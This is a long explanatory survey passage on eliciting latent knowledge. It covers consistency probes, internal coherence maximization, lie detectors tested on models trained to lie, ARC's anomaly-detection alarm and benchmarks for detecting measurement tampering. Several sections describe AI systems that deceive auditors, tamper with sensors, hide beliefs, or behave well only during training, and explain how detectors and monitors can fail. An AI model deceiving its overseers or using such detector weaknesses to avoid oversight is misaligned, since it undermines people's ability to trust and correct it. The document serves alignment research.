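### Alice's opinion

With "Banana" and "Shed" in the prompts, the probes of Farquhar and colleagues were right about the reviews half of the time, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes separated the two words perfectly, but others that differed only in their random starting values did not.

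Real datasets don't have "Banana" added to their examples, so the researchers tried a setup closer to ELK. They introduced a character called Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and added her randomly chosen opinion of each review's sentiment. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting the sentiment of the review itself. The effect was weaker in a model further trained to follow instructions, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

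In a third experiment, the task was to identify a text's topic. Alice never stated her opinion of the text, but the prompt explained that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer on companies, as Alice would have, and did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answer. Mallen and colleagues trained quirky language models with a similar character, Bob, but in that work people supplied labels from contexts where the model answered correctly.

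These probes behave much like human simulators, since their outputs match what somebody in the situation thinks. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the experiment with the stated opinions might instead detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. Under either explanation, the probe doesn't track the sentiment of the review itself.

Requiring more consistency, for instance that the probe's answers also respect "and" and "or", would rule out the random words but not Alice, because a person's beliefs also mostly respect negation and conjunction. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem with any method that searches for properties of knowledge, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people.

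Collin Burns has suggested that there may be only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Even a long list might be manageable, since a well-chosen question can eliminate half the candidates, and ten such questions would reduce 1,000 to one. But a question helps only if people can answer it and the remaining candidates give different answers. The model's knowledge differs from its representation of human opinion only where people are wrong, and on those questions people would eliminate the model's knowledge.

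The wording of the prompt also mattered. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes did better when the prompt told the model to read each question literally, and also when it said that a careful "Professor Smith" was answering. If the probes found what the model knows, these changes shouldn't have made a difference. Researchers have no principled way to choose a prompt without labels to show which one works best.

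*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives a reason to expect this sensitivity. A language model can base its response on anything the prompt includes or leaves out, so clever wording alone can't reveal what the model thinks independently of the context. Probing was supposed to avoid this problem by reading the model's activations instead of its output, but the activations depend on the same context.

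Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS, which is trained without labels, and an earlier probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained with labels. Both failed to generalize in very basic ways. A short online version, *still no lie detector for llms*, names the model as LLaMA 30b. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and they too argued that consistency alone can't identify truth. Since the probe trained with labels also failed, the lack of labels can't fully explain CCS's failure.

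Researchers have tried to repair CCS by removing the distraction. The subtraction in CCS takes out the most prominent difference within each pair, the one between "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. The paper proposes sorting the pairs into clusters and subtracting the averages within each cluster. For the movie reviews, this would mean subtracting separate averages for "Banana" and "Shed", so that the words no longer stand out. The most prominent feature is then something else, which may be truth or may be Alice's opinion.

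### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses a different signal. The model labels a whole dataset, and ICM looks for the set of labels in which each is easiest to predict from the others.

To score a set of labels, the researchers show the pretrained model all the examples and every label except one, then record the probability it gives the missing label. They repeat this for every label and add up the logarithms of the probabilities. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 90%, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. If it gives each label 50%, no better than guessing, the sum is 4 × ln 0.5, or about −2.77. Labels score higher when they follow a rule the model recognizes.

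A set in which every label is "true" would also be easy to predict, so a second term subtracts a point for each logical contradiction, such as two different answers to one math problem both labeled "true". The full score is α times the first sum, minus the number of contradictions, where α usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with the claims that lying is more harmless than honesty and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, along with the reverse of each. The two claims in each pair must have opposite labels, which leaves four logically consistent sets of labels. A model trained on a great deal of human writing gives the set in which honesty and correct code are more harmless a higher probability than the set in which lying and cheating are, because of what "harmless" means. ICM improves on CCS here because the word "harmless"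 in the prompt determines which set is chosen, whereas CCS can't tell which of its two groups of claims is the true one.

Nobody can score every possible set of labels, since 2,000 examples have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings. The algorithm starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model considers likeliest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, which lets the search recover from poor early choices. The probability of keeping a change that lowers the score shrinks over time, as a setting called the "temperature" falls. The algorithm accepts a 2-point drop about 82% of the time at the starting temperature of 10, and about 14% of the time at a temperature of 1. Even when the researchers made all of the starting labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

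The researchers then fine-tuned models on the labels that ICM had chosen. The results below are accuracies on held-out questions.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on people's or reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (reference) |
| Common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (reference) |
| More helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (people) |

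Wen and colleagues write that at first they thought these results were too good to be true. They repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them reproduced it with separate code.

The misconceptions task is directly relevant to the human simulator, because labels that follow popular belief would also predict one another. ICM could have settled on those labels, but it reached 90.9% accuracy instead. However, people have already noticed and written about these misconceptions, and the model's training data probably included the corrections.

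### Better than the people

Another task is closer to the situation ELK describes, because the model can do it better than people can. Wen and colleagues took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Five people labeled 100 test pairs and were right 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On the 48 pairs they labeled as training examples, they were right 53.8% of the time. ICM reached about 80% without showing the model any correct answers, as good as training on the correct answers.

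Labels that matched people's guesses about an author's gender would also have been coherent, and they would have scored about 60%, but the search found labels that scored higher. One possible reason is that the model learned from an enormous amount of writing by men and women, and from far fewer guesses about who wrote what. If so, the search did better because the training text made the differences in writing easier to learn than people's guesses, and the reverse could be true for another question.

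People were bad at the task, and the researchers could measure the 80% only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make ICM fail. They imagined a person who prefers poems about the sun and had a model write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. The prompt was only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. This is hardly a defect, since no method could guess an arbitrary preference that the prompt doesn't mention. But it shows that ICM finds concepts that the model already has and that the prompt points to. A person has to name the concept, and the model has to interpret that name correctly.

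That requirement makes ICM hard to apply to the SmartVault. ARC's predictor forecasts camera footage and may not process language at all, in which case nobody could prompt it with "the diamond is safe". A language model could take that prompt, but it has learned how people use "safe" mostly from cases people understood.

In a larger trial, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A different reward model scored this assistant about as well as one trained in the same way from Anthropic's production-quality human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on math and coding. They still expect people to write the principles an assistant should follow and to check that the model interprets them as intended. That check can be difficult when the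 model applies a principle such as "harmless" to actions people don't understand, and people who could do it reliably would not need the method.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats ICM, debate and several other techniques as ways of making a model's behaviors jointly likely, with likelihood measured by the pretrained model. One theorem shows that this improves the model when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produces the real answers. The paper calls the search unsupervised but the full training pipeline semi-supervised.

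On this view, the human contribution comes from the pretraining text instead of from labels. If people are wrong about something in most of what they write, and nothing else in the text contradicts the mistake, the most coherent labels may repeat it. If the text contains enough indirect evidence, as it seems to for the blog posts, the model can do better than the people who wrote the text. A researcher who can't check the answers has no direct way to tell which is happening.

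### Harder datasets

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because, in the usual datasets, nothing stands out more than truth, each answer is right about half of the time, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack these properties and ran a range of methods on them. In place of ICM they used a related method that takes less compute, in which the model labels examples, sees its own labels in the next prompt and labels again. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's, so the results strongly suggest how ICM would perform but don't test it directly.

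They first added distractions to math solutions. When the prompt included a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Accuracy seems to fall more when the distraction is more prominent to the model.

A second test used political statements, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. Every method gave answers that matched the leaning labels when the prompt asked about leaning, but all but one group of methods still matched leaning better when the prompt asked about correctness. Naming the concept in the prompt was therefore not always enough. The model surely understands the word "correct", but political leaning stood out more.

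The example with 10 and 11 shows why the balance of the data matters. If every training text that ends in "Yes" is true, all of them have the value 11, and every text that ends in "No" has the value 0. Subtracting the averages then leaves 0 everywhere, which removes the information about truth. As this explanation predicts, Canavan and colleagues found that CCS got worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, it did as well as before or better. The explanation doesn't predict this result, which they call surprising.

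An owner worried about theft would normally have unbalanced data. The researchers imitated this with sequences of computer commands, a few of them malicious and the rest safe. When the training sets were 99% or 100% safe, no method that relied on them scored above 0.75 on AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on number comparisons that people had labeled, a much easier task, scored 0.87 on the larger of two models, the best result of any method there, but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

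Finally, the researchers mixed math solutions with political statements about what society ought to do, on which a model should be unsure. They measured what share of the spread in a method's scores came from the math. The share would be close to 100% if scores for the political statements stayed near the middle, and 50% if both kinds got equally confident scores. It was below 60% for every method. An owner who used one of these methods to ask about the diamond would get an equally confident answer whether or not the model knew.

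Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and pairing a search without labels with training on easy labeled cases. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. They worry most that these failures would go unnoticed in real use, since the methods are most useful where nobody has correct answers to compare with.

Even this study relied on correct labels from people for two choices. The researchers used the network layer where CCS did best on the unmodified math problems. For each unsupervised probe, they also chose whether a high or low score would mean "true" by checking which gave the better result.

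### Human statements as evidence

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues take a broader approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act on goals of its own. One intended use is to help researchers build smarter AI systems safely, a job Bengio and colleagues consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. Their measures to keep the system from becoming an agent include training it on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world and restricting it to counterfactual queries, which ask what would happen in a hypothetical case.

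A system without goals has no motive to deceive anyone. This removes one danger, but not the one ELK addresses, because the human simulator has no motive to deceive either. The proposal is relevant to ELK because of how it treats text. An ordinary language model learns to imitate sentences such as "Bad air causes the flu." A Scientist AI would treat that sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it. It would treat whether bad air causes the flu as a separate, hidden variable, and estimate its value from everything people have written and measured.

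Eliciting latent knowledge requires distinguishing whether the diamond is safe from whether its owner would say it is. If these are represented as statements about different variables, the system could conclude that the owner is sincere in saying yes but mistaken, because a pawnbroker's records are better explained by a theft.

But something has to connect the first sentence to the facts. Suppose that three guards report independently on each of many nights, that the diamond is safe on half of them, and that each guard is right 90% of the time. All three then report "safe" on 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%, of the nights. If we instead label the safe nights "stolen" and the stolen nights "safe", and assume that each guard is *wrong* 90% of the time, every combination of reports is exactly as likely as before. The reports alone can't show which labeling is right. CCS has the same ambiguity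 with its two groups.

An assumption that people are usually right would settle the question, as would a few sentences that the system accepts as facts, but people have to supply both. Proved theorems and instrument readings are natural candidates for such facts, though a thief may have tampered with an instrument in a vault.

Training on accepted facts also brings back the problem of easy training cases. If every unattributed sentence in training states an established fact, the system could learn that such sentences describe the world, or only that a careful author would state them without qualification. The proposal has an advantage over imitation because it gives the system a way to represent the difference between what is true and what people say, but the format of the data doesn't guarantee that the system will represent it correctly.

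### Knowing what the model believes

To test any of these methods on a model that hides something, a researcher has to know what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tried to meet this requirement directly, using 13 models trained to hold beliefs that contradict what they say. To confirm the beliefs, the study relied on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and checked that the beliefs carried over to new tasks.

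The study compared four lie detectors: a judge that reads the chain of thought, a detector that uses the probabilities of the model's answers, and two probes on activations. On 31 models that were only instructed to lie, all four detectors worked better when the model was more capable. On the 13 trained models, the probability-based detector and the probes did much worse. The judge still did well, with an average accuracy of 0.82 across lies and honest answers. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

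The judge's better result is partly due to how the study selected models. The study included a model only if its hidden belief was visible in its written reasoning, which the judge reads. It would have excluded a model whose knowledge of the theft was present only in its activations, because nobody could have confirmed that the model knew.

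## Comparing the reasons behind a prediction

People expect facts to fit together. For example, a diamond on the pedestal at 7:10 is very probably still there at 7:11. A direct translator and a human simulator can both give answers that meet such expectations, so checking their answers for consistency across many scenes may not separate them. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues suggested that training could look at *why* each reporter's answers fit together. They wrote that this was probably the approach to ELK they were most excited about, but conceded that it was vague.

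### Why the answers fit together

The translator's answers fit the expected relationship because something inside the predictor corresponds to it. In a simple case, one of the predictor's neurons is active when the diamond is in the room at minute 10, another is active when it is there at minute 11, and a large weight connects them. The translator reads both neurons, so its two answers usually agree. The simulator ignores these neurons and searches for a story about the forecast video that a person would believe. Its answers agree because people expect a diamond to stay where it is.

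Christiano and colleagues loosely define a reason as a way of verifying that a reporter will probably be consistent. One way is to run the predictor and reporter on many scenes and count the failures, but pointing to the weight between the two neurons explains the same agreement much faster. Training could search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and ARC had three ideas for using the reason.

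Training could favor consistency that has a simple explanation. The translator's consistency should follow from a few local facts about the predictor. The simulator's consistency needs a longer explanation, because facts about the predictor first have to explain patterns in the video, and those patterns then have to explain why the inferred story is consistent.

The comparison could also favor reasons that depend on the predictor over those that depend on the reporter. If a reporter worked out a way to look consistent, explaining its apparent consistency would often require mentioning its reasoning about what training rewards. This approach is closest to the original intuition, but Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to define it.

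The last idea is to treat consistency as evidence that people and the predictor are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter matches up the right parts of their models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reporter in a million is correct in this way, that a correct reporter meets every expectation people check, and that a random one meets each with probability 1/4. A correct reporter is then 4¹⁰, or about a million, times more likely than a random one to meet ten expectations, so a reporter that meets all ten is about as likely as not to be correct. After 15 expectations, the probability is about 99.9%. But a reporter that searches for consistent stories would meet all 15 whether or not it matched up the right parts, so its success is not evidence that it is correct, and the probability stays at one in a million.

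### Estimates that fall short of proof

These ideas all require a definition of a reason. Proof is too strict a standard, since ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove that a complicated predictor will predict a diamond staying in place from one moment to the next. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a weaker standard, which they call a heuristic argument. It works like a proof, except that it may treat two quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

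The first example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. A number near 10,000 has about an 11% chance of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both are true about 1.2% of the time, so there should be about one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. But if x is odd, x + 2 is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. For large numbers, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same first guess for x and x + 1 would be badly wrong, because one of them is always even, so they can't both be prime when x is greater than 2.

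The paper also works through a small circuit with three on-off inputs. Its last step outputs 1 when exactly one of two signals is 1. Assuming the steps are independent, each signal is 1 with probability 3/8, and the output is 1 with probability (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The circuit actually outputs 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, or 25%. The two signals share an input, so they agree more often than independent signals would. An argument that pointed this out should lower the estimate.

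Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that takes any set of such arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have, such as ignoring irrelevant or repeated arguments, and know of no algorithm with all six. Even a good algorithm could make a worse guess when given a valid argument. If three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the guess to 1, which is further from the true sum if the other two are both −1.

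People judge whether such an algorithm works. Christiano and colleagues would test it on arguments that mathematicians already find convincing, and it should accept those without accepting spurious ones, though they have no definition of "spurious". They estimated from a random sample of Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, partly because they were judging their own arguments.

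### An alarm in place of a reporter

By November 2022, ARC had shifted almost entirely to studying the reasons behind predictions, as Christiano explained in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The new approach is to work out why the *predictor* forecasts a picture of a diamond and whether it does so for the usual reason, which doesn't require a reporter.

The owner of the SmartVault starts by collecting a trusted set of scenes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. In these scenes the predictor forecasts a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond that looks consistent across camera angles and stays the same from one minute to the next. An algorithm then searches for an explanation of this pattern in the predictor's weights and the kinds of scenes it receives. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that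 the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

Later, the owner considers a new plan, and the predictor again forecasts that the picture will show a diamond. The algorithm checks whether the old explanation accounts for the new forecast. If a robber swaps the diamond for a glass copy between two frames, the old explanation fails because the atoms on the pedestal have changed. The picture stays the same only because the robber chose a copy that reflects light in the same way. The old explanation would also fail for a replica that was correct to the last atom. Atoms normally keep their arrangement because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a large disturbance happens to reproduce the same arrangement. In both cases, the owner rejects the plan.

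This doesn't require anyone to translate the predictor's concepts. The explanation can be written entirely in the predictor's own variables, and the owner doesn't need to know which of them represent a diamond, so an ontology mismatch does less harm. But the owner learns less than narrow elicitation was meant to reveal. The alarm shows only that something unusual produced the picture, not what it was.

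ARC proposes a small test in the Game of Life, on a grid 100 cells wide. One sensor reports whether the cell at (25, 25) is alive, and a second reports on the cell at (75, 75). In the trusted set, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has traveled between them at one cell every four steps. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. A working method would flag this case even if the people running it did not know about gliders.

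A real predictor probably has many reasons to forecast a diamond, and some tampering may have slipped into the trusted set. ARC therefore has people choose a small number, ε, larger than the share of the pattern that bad reasons explain. Any selection of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the pattern counts as "plausibly good". A new forecast passes only if every plausibly good selection explains it. The table shows an invented example in which ε is 0.1%.

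| Why the picture shows a diamond | Share of the trusted set | Can a plausibly good selection leave it out? | New scene with this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | 97% | No | Passes |
| The door kept a thief out | 2.92% | No | Passes |
| Somebody tampered with the camera | 0.05% | Yes | Alarm |
| A cleaner moved the diamond and put it back | 0.03% | Yes | Alarm |

The algorithm catches the tampering without anyone telling it which reason is bad. It also raises a false alarm about the cleaner, because it can't distinguish a rare harmless cause from a rare harmful one. ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable. If the trusted set is clean enough, the owner could choose a smaller ε. The owner could also ask the vault for plans whose causes are about as common as they were in the trusted set.

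### What the owner still has to decide

People don't have to label every trusted scene correctly. This improves on the baseline strategy, where each predictable mistake favors the human simulator. But they still need to know roughly how many mistakes they could have made. If hidden tampering made up 0.2% of the trusted set in the example above, every plausibly good selection would include some of it, and the alarm would stay silent for similar thefts later. The owner can't count thefts that look like ordinary nights, and so again has to trust that whoever or whatever ran the vault could not have carried one out.

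People also choose the behavior that the algorithm explains. In the example, a diamond appears on camera. If the vault also holds a ruby and nobody asked the algorithm to explain why the ruby appears, a robber could take it without raising this alarm.

The hardest decision is which new reasons are harmless. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted scenes, the normal reason the picture shows it safe is that nobody tried. If the vault later stops a robber with a clever new defense, the diamond is safe for a new reason, so ARC expects that the alarm may flag the defense just as it would flag a tampered camera. An owner who rejects every flagged plan would lose the creative solutions that made a powerful AI worth having. ARC replies that such an AI could still do superhuman work through familiar causes. When anomaly detection serves another purpose, such as catching an AI that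 behaved well only during training, flagging everything unusual and having people investigate may be enough.

ARC also proposes a way to tell defenses from thefts using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the vault fights off a robber, both sensors look right because the diamond is safe. If the robber tampers with both sensors, each looks right because of what he did to it, and the diamond's safety no longer connects the two readings. ARC would look for an explanation that accounts for each new reading separately and for the readings' agreement in the trusted set, but not for their agreement in the new scene. If there is one, the algorithm raises the alarm.

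A copy with the right look and the right weight may be harder to catch, because both readings then come from one object. The owner would need a third sensor that responds differently to glass, and somebody would have to think of it. ARC hopes to use the very large number of relationships among real sensors. In 2022 it had mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

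### Four datasets of tampered measurements

Researchers can test part of this plan without a theory of explanations. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether an event happened. Each has a trusted set, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, where they are sometimes all positive even though the event did not happen. A detector must score these fake positives lower than real ones without seeing the correct answers for the untrusted set during training.

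One dataset is based on the SmartVault. Each example is a short computer program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that starts out containing a diamond. The program prints the greatest shine and the greatest hardness in the list, along with a text description that should contain the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a hard rock, while the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives.

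For another dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may try to deceive an auditor instead. In a third, which Roger and colleagues call very artificial, the task is to determine whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits, when other edits can leave similar traces. In the last, the task is to determine whether a computer program is correct, using its test results as measurements. A function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first would still pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

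The detectors start with a language model trained to predict the measurements. One method trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples with all-positive measurements from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look stranger than new but real ones. This method, which Roger and colleagues call dirtiness probing, comes closest to ARC's alarm. Another method, described earlier for sensor tampering, learns from cases where the measurements contradict one another. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether all the measurements are positive, along with the detectors' results.

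| Dataset | Predicting the measurements | Detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | 0.93 | Four methods did much better than simple baselines |
| Stories | 0.91 | Learning from contradictions worked best, but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | 0.75 | Learning from contradictions and dirtiness probing beat the baselines |
| Program correctness | 0.80 | No method improved much on the baselines |

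The paper is inconsistent about how much room for improvement remains on the diamond programs. According to its summary, the four methods come close to a detector trained on the correct answers, but according to its main text, none of them do. On the stories, some detectors trained only on the trusted set scored below 0.5, which means that what they had learned from it tended to make them rank fake positives above real ones.

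This is evidence about detectors that look for statistical differences in activations, since none of them explains why the model predicts what it does.

 None of these results shows how an alarm based on explanations would perform.

Roger and colleagues also made several choices that the owner of a real vault would have to make without knowing the answers. They wrote 105 templates for the actions in the diamond programs and identified the 29 that can't tamper with the measurements, so they knew the trusted set contained no tampering. They used the correct answers for the untrusted data to decide which methods to present in the main part of the paper. They also removed from the test set the programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without the diamond. A diamond detector and a tampering detector would disagree about these programs. The researchers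 considered either detector useful, but an owner would have to decide which one the alarm should be.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) found similarly uneven results. The anomaly detectors it tested discriminated well on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them.

### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

An alarm based on explanations works only if an algorithm can distinguish normal causes from abnormal ones in a reasonable amount of time. ARC questioned this in the title of its essay *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, partly because of its plan with the power-cutting device. ARC also wrote in 2022 that finding explanations seemed quite difficult and had a good chance of being impossible under any plan.

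Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated in the extreme way that could hide a human simulator. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post giving ARC researcher Mike's own view of the agenda, argues that if someone could scramble a neural network's weights this way, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. A predictor might then have one routine that forecasts a diamond because the diamond is there and another that forecasts one because the camera is broken, and no practical analysis of the weights would show which had run.

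ARC proposes recording each new piece of structure in the network as it appears during training, before anything can hide it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an explaining algorithm that runs alongside training and is allowed to take about as long. That would double the computation required, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding catastrophe. Whether such an algorithm exists is an open question.

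ARC gave another reply in 2022. It suspected that in the cases where its methods for finding explanations break down, gradient descent couldn't learn the direct translator even with correct labels. If so, no approach to ELK would work in those cases, and they don't count against this one in particular. That is a fair defense of the research plan, but an owner with such a predictor would still have no alarm.

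### ARC's program in 2025 and 2026

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress toward either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it is hard. Christiano estimated a 25% chance that major progress would change their picture within a year. By the end of 2022, ARC had a new plan and a well-described open problem about heuristic arguments, but no algorithm, so it had come closer to understanding the difficulty than to solving the problem. When Filan (2023) interviewed ARC's Mark Xu the following summer, ARC still hoped that formalizing heuristic arguments would lead to a mathematical definition of an anomaly.

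In 2025, ARC reorganized its work around the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as someone could by running it on random inputs. ARC's matching sampling principle is the belief that this is always possible. The estimate has to come from the network's structure. Suppose a network takes n on-off inputs, a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and 100 test runs all give 1. Sampling alone would give an estimate of 1. ARC's estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the output for only 100 inputs and give no structural reason to expect the same from the others.

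Examining a network's structure can be useful because the network might behave differently when nobody is testing it. Structure can also reveal events too rare to show up in tests. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe therefore has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating that by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each one separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

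ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, since only an algorithm has to read it. This removes one use of human judgment that most interpretability research depends on.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports progress toward the new goal. A version of a method from the 2022 paper now does significantly better than sampling on wide, simple networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer without running the network on any particular input. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, four years after its contest for ELK proposals. But random networks have learned nothing, so they contain no concept of a diamond to elicit, and extending the method to trained networks is harder.

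Anomaly detection has become less central to ARC's work, and *A Mike's-Eye View* lists it as an optional ingredient that is mostly on hold. According to the post, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the post's author doubts that anyone at ARC can explain in detail how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC hasn't abandoned the original problem, and its website still describes explanations as the most promising approach to the broader agenda in its ELK report.

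Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes its program in *returning to arc* as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding one for a neural network is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete, and thinks there is a significant chance of learning within 6 to 12 months if the approach has failed. He says ARC has done little recent work on defining training goals by the causes of what people observe, as anomaly detection would, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

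Setting anomaly detection aside leaves ELK's original question open. *Competing with sampling* describes a scheme in which a "catastrophe detector" classifies a model's outputs, and ARC estimates how often the detector would classify one as catastrophic. The detector might consist of several language models that investigate anything suspicious, though ARC acknowledges that a smarter model could fool it. If a detector judges the vault by its video, even a perfect estimate gives only the probability that a theft will be visible. *A Mike's-Eye View* treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem, and describes choosing what to align an AI to as the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.
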